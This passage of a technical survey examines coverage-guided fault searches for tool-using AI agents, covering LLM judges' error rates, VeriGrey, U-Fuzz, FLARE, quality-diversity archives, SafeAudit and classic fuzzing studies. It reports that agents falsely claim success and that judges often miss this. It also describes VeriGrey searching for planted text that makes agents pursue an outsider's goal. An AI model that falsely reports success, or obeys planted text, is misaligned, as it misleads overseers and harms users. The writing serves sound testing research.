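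The reviewers saw only the steps a judge had flagged, so these figures don't show how many errors the judges missed. Qwen3 wrongly flagged few steps, but it found only 216 real errors, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort.

Some important behaviour is especially easy for judges to miss, such as an agent's false claim of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges had to distinguish real successes on τ²-bench from runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success. No combination of judge and prompt scored above an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, the judges tended to treat a long series of calls as evidence that the agent had finished, whether or not the calls changed anything.

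### What a 1% error rate does to novelty

Suppose a fixed list includes 20 rare categories, none of which occurs in a given run, and the judge wrongly assigns each one 1% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that the run gets at least one false category is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

If the judge wrongly assigns each of 20 categories in 1% of runs, and a mistake on one category doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, about 18% of runs would be labelled with behaviour that never happened. A confusing run might cause several mistakes at once, and fewer runs would then be affected. The figure would be 1% if all 20 mistakes always occurred together and 20% if no two ever occurred in the same run.

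After 100 such runs in a search, if the judge's errors are independent between runs, the expected number of categories it has falsely assigned at least once is 20 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 12.7. The search will have kept up to that many useless faults. It will also have recorded those categories as already seen, so it will discard a later run in which a fault actually causes one of them.

A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic. *Ask Your Advisor* cites MAST's own validation, in which the judge matched the experts on 94% of labels, with a κ of 0.77. If false labels and missed labels were equally common, these figures imply that each failure mode was present about 15% of the time and that the false-positive rate was about 3.5%. At that rate, a run with none of the 14 modes would have a 39% chance of getting at least one false label.

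Skill Coverage averages 61 constraints per run. If the judge is wrong on 11.4% of them, as the comparison with people suggests, about seven coverage labels per run are wrong. The benchmark's average can still be roughly accurate because false and missed labels partly cancel out, but they don't cancel out in a search, which acts on individual labels.

A tester can estimate the false-positive rate by running the judge on baseline runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated refund desk, where a program generated correct runs and then made copies with one fault in each. A judge based on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also all 100 correct ones. Qwen 2.5 14B flagged 33 of the correct runs when it was given only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged none when it was given every step and instructions to check each one.

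A judge model that raises no false alarms for a category in 100 runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If 20 categories each had that rate and their errors were independent, 52% of runs would get at least one false label.

Having the judge read a trajectory several times helps only if it makes different mistakes each time. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from a majority vote over three readings. Rerunning the agent, as with other signals, removes one-off mistakes but not a misreading that the same behaviour triggers every time.

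Another safeguard is to require a quotation from the trajectory for every label, as AutoTraceGT does. An ordinary program can check that the quoted words occur at the step given and reject the label if they don't. This catches invented evidence but not real evidence that the judge has misunderstood. The quotation should also come from a part of the trajectory that can support the label. Tan and colleagues, for example, don't accept an agent's own claim of compliance as evidence unless the constraint is about the final message itself. A judge can't quote an action the agent didn't take, so for a label such as "never checked the order", a program should search the log for the missing call.

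### Tokens and money

Unlike signals from the log, a judge's labels require further model calls, and their cost depends mostly on how many times the judge reads the trajectory. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) estimates that judging one coding trajectory takes about 28,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, or about 7 cents at the GPT-4o prices it quotes.

| Method | Input tokens per run | Cost per run |
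|---|---|---|
| Tool names or pairs from the log | 0 | $0 |
| One call with the whole list of categories | 28,000 | $0.07 |
| One call for each of 20 categories | 560,000 | $1.44 |
| One call for each of 61 constraints | 1,708,000 | $4.39 |

Bhardwaj estimates that an agent run on a complex task costs $5 to $15. One judge call adds little to that, but 61 calls could cost nearly as much as the run. Tan and colleagues kept the cost down by using a cheap judge.

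Showing the judge less of the run also saves money. In *MCAIR* (2026), GPT-4o-mini used 1,160 tokens per run when it read only the final answer and 4,960 when it read the full trajectory. Mohammadi's results suggest that the saving isn't worth it, because a judge that reads only the final answer can't detect a fault that leaves that answer unchanged.

Filtering the categories before judging may be a better way to save calls and tokens. *Signals and Queries* (2026) compared ways to decide which of 36 policies applied at each turn of a conversation. Judging each policy separately took 36 calls and about 69,000 tokens per turn. Small trained classifiers needed only one call to an embedding model and 37 microseconds of computing. They were less precise than the judge, so the paper suggests having a judge check only the policies that the classifiers select.

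### When the judge changes

A search compares each run's labels with those of all earlier runs, so the judge has to stay the same throughout. Otherwise a new version of the judge may give an old behaviour a label that no earlier run received, and the search will record that behaviour as new.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, and the new Gemma model was possibly stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Between the old and new versions, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, though some of that turnover would occur if the same version scored the proposals twice.

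These results are for scores given to proposals, and categories assigned to agent runs may hold up better. The new Mistral model still listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, even though its scores had become useless. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, so a judge's output depends on the prompt as well as the model. It also depends on reasoning effort. In Counsel, 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags were false at low effort and 16% at high effort.

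Freezing the judge means fixing the exact model version, prompt, settings, list of categories and evidence format. This is easiest with an open model that the tester stores locally, since a provider can update a hosted model without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects such updates by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. Because the examples never change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. The method detected a silent change from one Gemini model to another in all 60 test runs.

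For a fault search, the set should include examples of the rare categories, since those labels determine which runs count as new. If the judge has to change, the tester can relabel the stored trajectories with the new judge. At 7 cents each, relabelling 100 runs would cost about $7.

Comparing published rates requires the same care. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST's original prompt and definitions but replaced the judge with GPT-5-mini. Its rates for its own agents before and after training can be fairly compared with each other, but not with rates from the original judge. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that three judge models given the same inputs and definitions disagreed about the detailed causes of failure.

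### Agreement with people and new failures

When a judge model's labels closely match those people assign, a tester can trust that a label such as "retried without checking" describes what the agent did, and can act on it. High agreement doesn't show that the behaviour is related to failure, because people can also agree perfectly about irrelevant behaviours, such as whether an email begins with a greeting.

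Two people agreed on 98% of the coverage labels in Skill Coverage, yet the configurations with the highest and lowest success rates covered almost the same share of constraints, 43.60% and 43.73%. Within configurations, successful runs covered more than failed ones. These results don't rule out using constraint coverage to guide a fault search, but the agreement figures don't support it.

Lu and colleagues come closer to testing prediction. They labelled the first half of each run with their discovered categories and trained a classifier to predict whether the run would fail. With GPT-5-mini, the AUROC was 0.62 for customer service, 0.75 for web browsing and 0.77 for software tasks. But they split training and test data by run rather than by task, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise difficult tasks.

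A judge's labels can be useful for search even when they agree poorly with people's. If a judge consistently uses "planning" for something a person would call "reasoning", the label misleads readers but can still separate one kind of run from another. A search depends more on whether the judge gives the same trajectory the same label twice, and whether faults with new labels lead to new failures. The human comparisons don't measure either of these, and measuring the second requires using the labels to guide an actual search, as in FLARE, which uses a model to match behaviours.

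## Search experiments: does keeping novel runs find more failures

Zhang and colleagues came closest to directly testing a coverage signal for tool-using agents when they ran VeriGrey without its tool-call feedback.

### VeriGrey with and without feedback

VeriGrey searches for text that, when planted in the data an agent reads, makes the agent pursue an outsider's goal. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a security benchmark with 97 user tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. Each task had its own search of up to 100 agent runs, with an average of 8.7 goals. The score is the share of goals the agent carried out at least once. AgentDojo has a handwritten check for each goal, so judging whether a goal was reached doesn't depend on the coverage signal.

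VeriGrey keeps inputs that produce new tool-call sequences and mutates each input once for every kind of novelty in its run (a new tool, a new transition or a new sequence). A run with a new tool almost always has a new transition and a new sequence too, so its input usually gets three mutations, while the input for a run that uses familiar tools and transitions in a new order gets one.

| Version, with GPT-4.1 | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
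|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| No feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Feedback, but a plainer way of rewriting inputs | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| Separate baseline program with neither | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

Without feedback, the score falls by 11.1 percentage points overall and by half on hard goals.

The table also suggests that feedback needs good mutations to be effective. With the plainer rewriting, VeriGrey scored only 2.1 points above the baseline on hard goals. With the better rewriting, feedback added 21.7 points. This comparison is rough because the baseline is a separate program, but the pattern makes sense. In the "bad!" example, keeping "bad4u" helps only if a reasonable share of its variants get closer to the crash.

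Zhang and colleagues ran each version once per task and report no variances or significance tests. Chance probably doesn't explain the result on hard goals, though. Seven of the eight percentages they report for hard goals equal a whole number of successes out of 97, which suggests one hard goal per task. That would mean 42 successes with feedback and 21 without. If the 97 attempts were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but tasks in the same environment share their goals, so the attempts aren't fully independent.

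### What the ablation changed

Switching off the feedback changed at least two things. The full version discards inputs that produce a familiar sequence and gives the others up to three mutations each. The version without feedback keeps every input and mutates each one once. The benefit could come from the choice of inputs, from the extra mutations, or from both. Two more versions would separate these effects. One would keep only inputs that produce new sequences but mutate each one once, and the other would keep every input but vary the number of mutations.

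VeriGrey also uses a language model to write each mutation, and the prompt includes the sequence of tool calls from the previous attempt. The model can use this sequence to infer how far the agent got and choose what to try next. Zhang and colleagues describe the ablated version as using no feedback from tool calls, but don't specify whether they also removed the sequences from this prompt. If they did, part of the 11.1 points may come from better-informed mutations rather than novelty.

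Run length is a third possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that their feedback tends to favour inputs that produce long, complex tool sequences, and that hard goals usually require more steps. A search that kept the longest runs might have done nearly as well. Favouring long runs could harm a fault search, since a run may be long only because the agent repeated a failing call.

It is also unclear how much the search discarded. If VeriGrey compares the full labels in its log, including arguments, almost every sequence counts as new and the search discards almost nothing. The two versions would then differ mostly in the number of mutations. But the rule also mentions new tools and new transitions, which suggests that it compares only tool names. Either way, VeriGrey doesn't rerun an input to confirm its novelty, so some of the sequences it keeps will seem new only because of sampling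 noise.

A smaller experiment on Gemini CLI illustrates why tool arguments can matter. In one search, the agent tried a different shell command on each attempt at a goal until one worked. All the commands went through the same tool, so a signal based only on tool names could have missed this progress, while one that included arguments would have recorded each new command. VeriGrey reached nine of ten goals on Gemini CLI and the baseline reached six, but this experiment did not test a version with only the feedback removed.

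### Reaching more memory, finding few extra failures

In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), Meng, Tang and colleagues tested a search for a more ordinary kind of fault in systems that let an agent store facts between conversations. The agent can use stored facts wrongly even when they are correct. If a customer moves house, for example, the memory may contain both addresses and return the old one first.

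U-Fuzz changes either the user's question or the memory. It might reword the question, ask about another person, update a fact, delete one, or change an unrelated one. It then compares the result with the original. U-Fuzz keeps a changed case if the system retrieves a memory entry that no earlier run retrieved, or if the ranked list of retrieved entries is new. It prioritizes rewordings that greatly change the ranking. It records failures separately and never uses that record in the search.

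Meng and colleagues gave every method a budget of 8,000 executions on one benchmark and 4,000 on another, and ran each method three times. The table shows the averages for two of the four memory systems on the first benchmark.

| Method | Mem0: failures | Mem0: entries reached | A-Mem: failures | A-Mem: entries reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 | 40% | 21.7 | 24% |
| A model chooses the changes | 22.0 | 47% | 29.7 | 39% |
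| A judge predicts which changes will cause failures | 23.3 | 41% | 35.7 | 38% |
| Feedback from newly reached entries only | 27.7 | 59% | 31.3 | 54% |
| Full U-Fuzz | 45.3 | 62% | 73.3 | 55% |

Coverage of memory entries was a poor guide to failures. Averaged over all four systems and both benchmarks, the search guided only by new entries reached 56% of the memory, compared with 41% when a model chose the changes without feedback. The guided search found only about a tenth more failures, roughly 30 instead of 27.

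Full U-Fuzz found about 55 failures on average but reached hardly any more of the memory (58%). Meng and colleagues conclude that a search has to explore different behaviour around entries it has already reached. A tool-using agent probably poses the same problem. The first call to `issue_refund` covers the tool, but the double refund appears only when the search keeps trying different faults on that tool.

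Novel rankings may not account for the whole improvement, because U-Fuzz also follows a schedule that tries every applicable type of change on every saved case before generating extra variants. Meng and colleagues state that all methods shared the same starting cases and budget, which leaves open whether the coverage-only search used this schedule. They also removed each kind of feedback in turn, which is a better test of what each contributes. They report that new entries mainly widened the search, while new rankings and large ranking changes helped it find distinct behaviour within memory it had already reached.

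The signal is also unusually close to what the oracle checks. The search rewards new rankings, and the oracle counts a failure if the old fact ranks above the new one after an update, regardless of the agent's final answer. The order of an agent's tool calls is not linked this directly to whether a customer received the right refund.

Meng and colleagues also hid the rankings and let U-Fuzz use only new kinds of response as feedback. It still found more failures than random changes or a model without feedback. Because U-Fuzz kept its schedule in this test, the result is stronger evidence that the whole program works than that response novelty helps.

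### FLARE's behaviour matrix

*FLARE* uses behaviour categories to guide a search on multi-agent systems. Before the search, a model reads the application's code and prompts and lists the behaviours each agent could show. FLARE arranges these in a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each behaviour. After a run, a model matches the log to the list and marks the behaviours that occurred. Intra-agent coverage is the share of behaviours marked so far.

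Inter-agent coverage is the share of permitted paths that the runs have followed, where a path is the order in which the agents take their turns. In a test application that makes short videos, the script writer goes first and the director last. There are two paths if the conversation is free-form, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can go in either order, but only one if the developer has fixed the order.

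The search varies the model behind an agent, the temperature and, where the application allows it, the agents' starting order. It leaves the user's request unchanged because a different request might have a different correct result. FLARE becomes more likely to reuse a starting case and type of mutation after a run that increases either kind of coverage, and less likely after a run that adds nothing.

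On 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines each, FLARE reached an average inter-agent coverage of 96.9%, compared with 87.4% for the best baseline. Fifteen applications at 100% and one at 50% would average 96.9%, so almost every application had no new inter-agent coverage left to guide the search. In applications with a single permitted path, one successful run reaches full coverage.

Intra-agent coverage was 91.4%, slightly above the 90.1% of LLM-Fuzzer, a baseline that rewrites the user's request. The lists of behaviours to cover include three abnormal kinds: saying nothing for three turns, looping after the work is finished, and drifting away from the task. Without these, both programs covered 100%. The only behaviours they missed were therefore close to failures themselves, so guiding the search towards them overlaps with the oracle's job of identifying failures.

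FLARE's most prominent result is the 61 failures it found. The introduction lists five crashes in addition to the 61, but the results tables include the crashes in the total.

| | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Other failures | 56 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

This comparison can't validate the coverage signal, because the three baselines could detect only crashes. One of them, LLM-Fuzzer, found one more crash than FLARE. The other 56 failures that FLARE found include an agent that analysed property in Milan when told to analyse Rome. The baselines' runs may have contained similar mistakes, but nobody applied FLARE's checker to their logs.

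FLARE didn't test a version without coverage feedback either. Some of the failures it found may not have required any search. In the video application, the director agent has to speak twice in a row to end the run, once to make the video and once to finish, but the configuration forbids consecutive turns. Any run that gets as far as making the video should expose the problem.

A further experiment replaced GPT-4.1, the model that FLARE uses for its own analysis, with Gemini 3 Pro.

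| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Intra-agent coverage | 91.4% | 81.6% |
| Statement coverage | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| Branch coverage | 81.7% | 84.7% |
| Failures other than crashes | 56 | 67 |

The FLARE paper describes coverage as stable, but only code coverage was. The two behaviour measures that guide the search both fell with Gemini, while the number of reported failures rose by a fifth. This doesn't show that lower coverage leads to finding more failures, because the same model writes the list of behaviours, matches runs to it and checks for failures. Gemini may have applied a stricter standard when matching runs and flagged more mistakes. Still, the behaviour measures vary so much with the model computing them that they are a weak basis for comparing searches.

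### Archives that keep the best item in each category

VeriGrey can keep any number of inputs as long as each produces a new sequence. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, limits the size of its archive by dividing the possible items into categories and keeping only the best one in each. It repeatedly picks an item from the archive, alters it, and assigns the result to a category. The new item enters the archive if its category is empty or if it scores higher than the item already there, so the method needs a quality score as well as a coverage signal.

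For the refund agent, the quality score could be the amount of money the agent wrongly pays out. A fault that causes a $30 overpayment would then replace one that causes a $5 overpayment in the same category. This score would be zero for every fault until the search finds its first failure, so the search would also need a measure of partial progress.

Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, use a score that could fill this gap. Their program writes maths problems to train a language model. The categories are settings, such as professional or recreational, and the archive keeps the most "learnable" problem in each. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the learnability is:

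*p*(1 − *p*)

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate on a problem, is highest, at 0.25, when the model solves the problem half the time. It is 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and zero at 0% or 100%. A fault search could use the same formula to favour faults that the agent survives only some of the time, since a small change to such a fault might make the agent fail consistently. The drawback is that estimating *p* takes several runs per fault.

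The archive alone did not help DéjàQ. The original model scored 62.6% on the harder of two extended sets of school maths problems. It scored 46.4% after training on an archive that only drew fresh examples from the original problem templates, and 65.5% after training on one that also mutated problems by rewriting them in several ways. Both archives used the same categories and scoring, so the difference came from the mutations, as it also seems to have in VeriGrey.

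Learnability also became misleading as the model improved. Highly learnable problems were less likely to be invalid (for example, to have a wrong answer key) before training, but more likely after it. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger model makes it harder to write new problems that are both valid and difficult, so flawed ones take up a larger share. The same could happen with faults. If a strong agent fails half the time under a fault, the fault may have made the task partly impossible, or the oracle may be rejecting good answers.

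### How much a full archive can prove

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) shows why serious faults may remain even after a search has tried faults in 96% of its categories and developers have fixed everything it found. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a maths problem. The search looks for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score.

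They distinguish three meanings of "covered":

- The search tried at least one edit in the category.
- The search found a harmful edit there.
- Someone has established an upper limit on how harmful any edit in the category can be.

Only the last supports a guarantee. Suppose a share *ρ* of the categories has such a limit, *ε*, and the worst severity in the remaining categories is *U*. If the repairs made nothing else worse, the average severity is at most:

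*ρε* + (1 − *ρ*)*U*

The worst case can still be as high as *U*, however large *ρ* is. Shihab and Afrin show this on a simulated grid of 576 categories with known severities, the worst of which is initially 1. They "repair" each category as soon as the search reaches it.

| Categories repaired | Worst severity left |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

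At 96%, the formula limits the average to 0.96 × 0.0167 + 0.04 × 0.6162 = 0.04, but one of the remaining categories still has a severity of 0.62.

A fault search may try one fault in a category and still miss the worst one. For example, the category "timeout on the refund tool" includes both a harmless timeout on `issue_refund`, which comes before the write, and a timeout that causes a double refund. A search that tries only the harmless one has still visited the category.

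Shihab and Afrin prove that a worst-case guarantee is possible if similar edits have similar effects and every possible edit is close to one the tester has checked. A tester of agents can't assume the first condition. Moving a timeout from just before a database write to just after it is a tiny change, but it turns a correct retry into a double refund.

Their experiments on real reward models don't show that the archive is a better search method either. With 45 attempts per solution and 25 categories, MAP-Elites found harmful edits in 10 categories, while random edits and a plain list of all combinations each found them in 12. A search for only the single most harmful edit found them in three, so abandoning variety did reduce coverage. When Shihab and Afrin retrained the reward model on the edits each method had found, edits from the other methods worked at least as well as those from the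 archive.

### Categories of faults and categories of behaviour

The categories in both archives describe the items that the search made. DéjàQ sorts problems by setting, and Shihab and Afrin sort edits by type and size. Neither records how the model behaved, although *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the features used for sorting in this method can include a solution's behaviour.

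For a fault search, the equivalent of these archives would be a grid of fault types and tools. The tester knows each fault's category before running the agent, so extracting it takes no work and sampling noise can't change it. But filling the grid shows only that the search tried many kinds of fault, and twenty different faults might all make the agent apologise and stop.

Shihab and Afrin's retraining experiment shows how such categories can overstate variety. All 20 harmful edits it used belonged to a single type out of the five, which adds confident but empty checking steps. Since the grid also divides edits by size, this one weakness could fill up to five categories.

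Unlike a grid of faults, categories of behaviour can separate the harmless timeout from the one that makes the agent pay twice, provided they include the environment state. But the tester has to run the agent to learn the category, may need to repeat the run, and may depend on a judge that makes mistakes. A search could use both, the grid to make sure it tries every kind of fault, and the categories to choose which faults to vary further. None of these experiments tested that combination.

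### Listing cases without feedback

Feedback can reward things other than novelty. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes a search favouring runs that came closer to a chosen function in the agent's code. A tester can also work through a systematic list without feedback.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program called SafeAudit. A model first lists plausible workflows, each a chain of tool calls, and looks for points where each could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matching contacts, and the agent might pick one without asking. The model then writes realistic user requests for each workflow. Many of the requests are ambiguous, but none come from malicious users. In the main experiment, SafeAudit wrote 500 test cases per environment, 20 for each of 25 groups of workflows.

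To test whether these cases reveal failures that an existing benchmark doesn't cover, the team turns the benchmark's failures into safety rules and adds them to the agent's instructions one at a time. The team removes a case as soon as the agent handles it safely. The uncovered rate is the share of all cases that remain after the last rule.

| Environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent | Model asked directly for unsafe cases | Model given a list of risk types | SafeAudit |
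|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 31.8% | 40.0% | 56.4% |
| Health | 20.2% | 21.8% | 69.6% |
| Travel | 28.6% | 46.4% | 51.8% |
| Social media | 22.6% | 24.2% | 63.4% |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of 36 combinations of environment and agent model. All three methods wrote the same number of cases and none used feedback, so the improvement came from organising the cases around tool-call workflows. Rates were lower for stronger agents. In a second set of environments, the rate was 7–13% for GPT-5 and 28–46% for Qwen3-32B.

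The rules also provide a practical definition of a distinct failure, which any comparison of searches needs. Two failures are distinct if a rule that prevents one doesn't prevent the other, so a hundred double refunds that one instruction would stop count as one failure. Sampling noise can distort the count. A case leaves the pool after one safe run, so an agent that fails only half the time on that case will probably pass at some point as the team adds rules, even if none of them helps.

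SafeAudit describes its method as "largely open-loop" and proposes feedback that would direct more cases to the groups with the most uncovered failures, but it doesn't test whether this would work better than the plain list.

### Searches on ordinary faults

None of these searches injected a timeout, an error or a partial result and then used the agent's reaction to choose the next fault. VeriGrey changed hostile text, FLARE changed models and turn order, and SafeAudit generated user requests. U-Fuzz came closest because it changed the agent's memory, and an outdated fact that ranks above its replacement resembles a tool returning old data. But U-Fuzz tested what the agent retrieved and answered, not how the agent used other tools afterwards, and it was allowed thousands of executions.

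The results may not carry over to tool faults, because a fault has only a few settings, while a language model can rewrite a sentence in countless ways. AgentCheck's 12 fault types and the refund agent's four tools give 48 combinations, so a tester with 100 runs could try every one without feedback. A guided search would have to do better than simply trying them all.

Guidance can help more on long tasks. With 12 fault types and 40 steps, there are 480 combinations before the tester varies a fault's duration or content, and 100 runs cover about a fifth of them. Novelty's usefulness in choosing those runs depends partly on how the search mutates faults, as it seems to in VeriGrey. If moving a fault by one step or extending it by one call rarely changes what the agent does, the search will gain little from keeping the original fault.

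## Earlier software and neural-network testing: does coverage predict undiscovered faults

Software testers have long disagreed about whether coverage predicts faults. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) lists twelve earlier studies, eight of which found some link between coverage and fault detection beyond the effect of running more tests.

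It helps to keep three claims apart:

- Test suites with more coverage find more faults.
- Among suites with the same number of tests, those with more coverage find more faults.
- A search that uses coverage to choose its next test finds more faults than one that ignores coverage.

A fault search on agents depends on the claim about searching, but most of the evidence from ordinary software concerns the other two claims. The claim about suites in general can hold even if coverage is useless for guiding a search. Suppose 20% of an agent's runs contain an unusual pair of tool calls, 5% of runs fail, and the two are unrelated. A larger suite then has more of both, on average, only because it has more runs. Ten runs yield an average of two unusual runs and half a failure, while 100 runs yield 20 and five.

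### Suites of equal size

Inozemtseva and Holmes measured this effect in five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random subsets of the tests that each program's developers had written, from three tests per subset up to 3,000 for the largest collections. They drew 1,000 subsets of each size, 31,000 in total, and counted how many mutants, or slightly altered copies of the program, each subset caught.

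The study ranked the test suites by coverage and by mutants caught, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered it, usually to below 0.7. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

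The link was even weaker when they counted only mutants on lines that the suite had run. In HSQLDB, a database, τ was −0.35 by this measure, even without controlling for suite size. Its high-coverage suites ran a lot of code but caught few of the mutants in it.

The study by Inozemtseva and Holmes can't show whether coverage predicts undiscovered faults, because every mutant it kept was a fault that some existing test already caught. They assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent to the original program and excluded it, which removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI.

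Other researchers dispute the result. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) re-examined the role of suite size. According to *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022), Chen's team considered grouping suites by size a serious threat to the study's validity and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments. Random suites of the same size may cover similar amounts of code, which would leave little difference in coverage to correlate with fault detection.

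*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014) compares test suites across many open-source projects, rather than many suites for one program, because developers usually have one suite and want to know whether it is good. Statement coverage was the best predictor of mutants caught. Adding suite size to the model didn't improve the prediction, but Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that this is hard to interpret when size and coverage rise together.

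### Ranking fuzzers by coverage

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman used real bugs, running ten fuzzers on 24 C programs with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each pair of fuzzer and program. The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports. Automatic grouping reduced these to 409 bugs, and two engineers reduced those to 235. In seven of the programs, no fuzzer found a bug.

Coverage and bugs found rose together during a campaign, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This is evidence for the general claim about suites, but it has the same weakness as comparing large and small suites. Both totals can only increase over time, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

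The team then compared fuzzers after equal amounts of time. The correlation between their rankings by branches covered and by bugs found was only about 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the two rankings usually conflicted on 10% to 20% of programs.

*In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this disagreement may come from noise in the bug counts. The researchers repeatedly split a set of programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

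| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Bugs are sparse in the 2022 study's FuzzBench data. Coverage on one half of that data predicted how fuzzers ranked by bugs found on the other half better than bug counts did. The two measures predicted the ranking about equally well on Magma, a benchmark with 138 known bugs that its developers put back into current versions of programs.

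A standard correction for noise divides the agreement between two measures by the square root of the product of their split-half figures. For Magma, this gives 0.61 ÷ √(0.78 × 0.60) = 0.89, so with enough programs, ranking these fuzzers by coverage or by bugs might give almost the same order. For FuzzBench the result is above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so the correction is only a rough guide.

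These results are fairly encouraging for using coverage to evaluate finished campaigns. They aren't evidence about using coverage to guide a search, because the studies compared established fuzzers with one another and included no version with the guidance switched off.

### Steering by coverage

Direct tests of using coverage to steer the search are harder to find. The AFL developers' trial on GNU patch found one distinct crash with full guidance and none without it. VeriGrey's ablation is the closest equivalent for agents.

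*Registered Report*, a 2022 study of AFL's design by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, compared rules for deciding which inputs to keep. Normal AFL keeps an input if it reaches anything new. One variant kept only inputs that raised a score based mainly on how much code they ran, and another used both rules. Each version ran 20 times on each of 25 programs with known bugs, for 23 hours each time. On a normalised score for bugs found, normal AFL got 83.3, the combination 83.1 and the score-only version 70.2.

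Rewarding novelty worked better than rewarding the amount of coverage. This is a reason to keep agent runs that show new behaviour rather than those that show the most behaviour, which would usually be the longest.

But the score-only version beat the other two on four of the 25 programs. One of these was PHP, where it covered almost no new code and behaved like a fuzzer with no guidance. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs were close to the starting inputs and that the other versions spent their time exploring elsewhere. A fault search on an agent could also waste runs on exploration if most failures are one mutation away from the faults it starts with.

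### How fine the signal should be

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Be Sensitive and Collaborative*, compared seven coverage measures inside the same fuzzer. They define one measure as more sensitive than another if it makes every distinction the other makes, and at least one more. If *C*(*P*, *I*) is the coverage of input *I* on program *P*, then *C*₁ is more sensitive than *C*₂ when:

- for every program and every two inputs, *C*₁(*P*, *I*₁) = *C*₁(*P*, *I*₂) implies *C*₂(*P*, *I*₁) = *C*₂(*P*, *I*₂), and
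- for at least one program and two inputs, *C*₂ is the same but *C*₁ differs.

The tool-call signals can be ranked by sensitivity. A call sequence with arguments is more sensitive than a sequence of tool names, which is more sensitive than consecutive pairs. Environment state can't be ranked with them because differences can appear in the calls but not the state, or in the state but not the calls. Reading the policy before or after looking up the customer's order changes the sequence but not the state. The same calls can also leave different states, depending on whether a timeout occurs before or after the refund.

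The main experiment used 205 programs from a US government hacking contest, most with a single planted vulnerability. The crash counts in the table are derived from the paper's pairwise comparisons, and `readelf` is an ordinary utility from a separate experiment.

| What the fuzzer treats as new | Contest programs crashed | Inputs kept on `readelf` |
|---|---|---|
| A branch | 89 | 8,461 |
| Two branches in a row | 87 | 8,758 |
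| Four branches in a row | 95 | 15,425 |
| Eight branches in a row | 94 | 35,429 |
| A branch with the function calls that led to it | 96 | 15,317 |
| A branch with the memory it writes | 86 | 63,009 |
| A branch with the memory it reads or writes | 77 | 91,982 |

Slightly more detailed coverage measures helped the fuzzer, but much more detailed ones hurt it. Tracking two branches did only slightly better than tracking one on average over ten rounds, so that difference means little. The memory measures kept so many inputs that the fuzzer couldn't mutate each one enough. One exception was a program with planted bugs, where the fuzzer found 301 of them with the most detailed measure and 261 with plain branch coverage.

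Wang and colleagues also traced how the crashes came about, which is the best evidence here for why steering works. Steering by branches together with their function calls crashed 13 programs that steering by branches alone didn't. In nine of the 13, the chain of inputs leading to the crash included at least one that branch coverage alone would have discarded. Steering by branches alone crashed six programs that the finer measure missed. The finer measure would have kept every input in those six chains, so it missed the crashes through chance or lack of time.

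Fioraldi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in AFL's counts of how often each branch runs. Removing the counts raised the bug score from 74.4 to 88.1 but, on a different set of programs, lowered the code coverage score from 99.6 to 98.0. For agents, counting retries could fill the corpus with faults that differ only in how many retries they cause.

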